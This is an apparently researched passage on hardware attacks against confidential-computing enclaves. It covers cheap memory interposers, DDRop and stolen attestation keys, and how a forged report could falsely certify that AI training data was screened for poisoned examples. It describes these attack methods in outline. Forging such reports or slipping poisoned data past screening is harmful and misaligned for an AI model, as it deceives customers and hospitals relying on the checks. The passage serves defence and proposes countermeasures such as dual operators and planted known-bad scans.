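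In 2025, Chuang and colleagues showed that an attacker with physical access to a server could defeat current enclaves using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They placed a small circuit board between the server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing through. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000.

The attack works because the same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted bytes. An attacker who sees the same bytes twice knows that the data have not changed, and can gradually work out a secret key from such repetitions. PC processors with SGX had stronger encryption that prevented this, but Intel gave it up to protect much more memory, which made room for large detectors.

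Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that had every security update. They could use such a key to sign an attestation report for any program, even one running outside an enclave. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a report from another computer's GPU while their own programs ran without protection.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack that uses $159 worth of parts. The attack device makes the memory ignore selected updates, so the processor reads old data as if they were current. The encryption does not reveal this, because old data still decrypt correctly. On Intel TDX, the researchers used the attack to replace a virtual machine's measurement, the fingerprint of its code, with that of a trusted program. The altered machine then passed attestation. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel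 TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes it as the first such attack to both read and change data in an up-to-date TDX system.

Intel and AMD responded to the 2025 attack by saying that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. Neither company plans to issue a fix, according to SC Media. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel considers it impossible to correct the encryption on existing processors with an update, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) also concludes that a fix requires new hardware. *TEE Anchor* adds that machines in guarded data centres are harder to attack because somebody has to install the device. De Meulemeester and colleagues warn that dishonest technicians, tampering during delivery or a government order could still give an attacker access.

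Ordinary attestation does not establish where a machine is. Some enclave users now check the location, or accept only particular processors known to be in secure places. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that a client could verify a genuine server but then send its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

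### What a forged report would mean for screened data

A company might release a model with a signed report that an approved filter screened its training data. If the company has a stolen attestation key, it can sign the report without running the filter, or after running a version that never flags anything. A customer who checked the signature, the code's fingerprint and the hash of the dataset would find nothing wrong. Any poison would still be in the data, and the customer might skip other checks because of the report.

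A forged attestation report would harm a hospital earlier, because the hospital releases the key to its scans only after checking the report. The forgery would give the operator readable copies of every scan, and discovering it later would not make the scans secret again.

How far a report can be trusted therefore depends on who controls the machine. A company that screens its own data on its own servers has physical access and a reason to cheat. A report from a large cloud provider is stronger evidence if the provider has no stake in the result, but the customer must then trust the provider's guards and staff as well as the hardware, and many people use enclaves to avoid trusting the provider.

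The customer can reduce this dependence by having two unrelated operators run the same filter on hardware from different manufacturers. Anyone who wanted to cheat would then have to forge both reports. Even if both operators were honest, their lists of flagged examples might differ slightly because of the rounding differences that Ge and colleagues found.

A hospital can also test the result directly by adding 20 scans with labels it knows to be wrong. A detector with a true-positive rate of 90% should flag about 18 of them, while an operator who flagged 5% of the scans at random would flag about one. The test would expose an operator who never ran the detector, but not one who ran it and then removed their own poisoned examples from the list of flagged scans.
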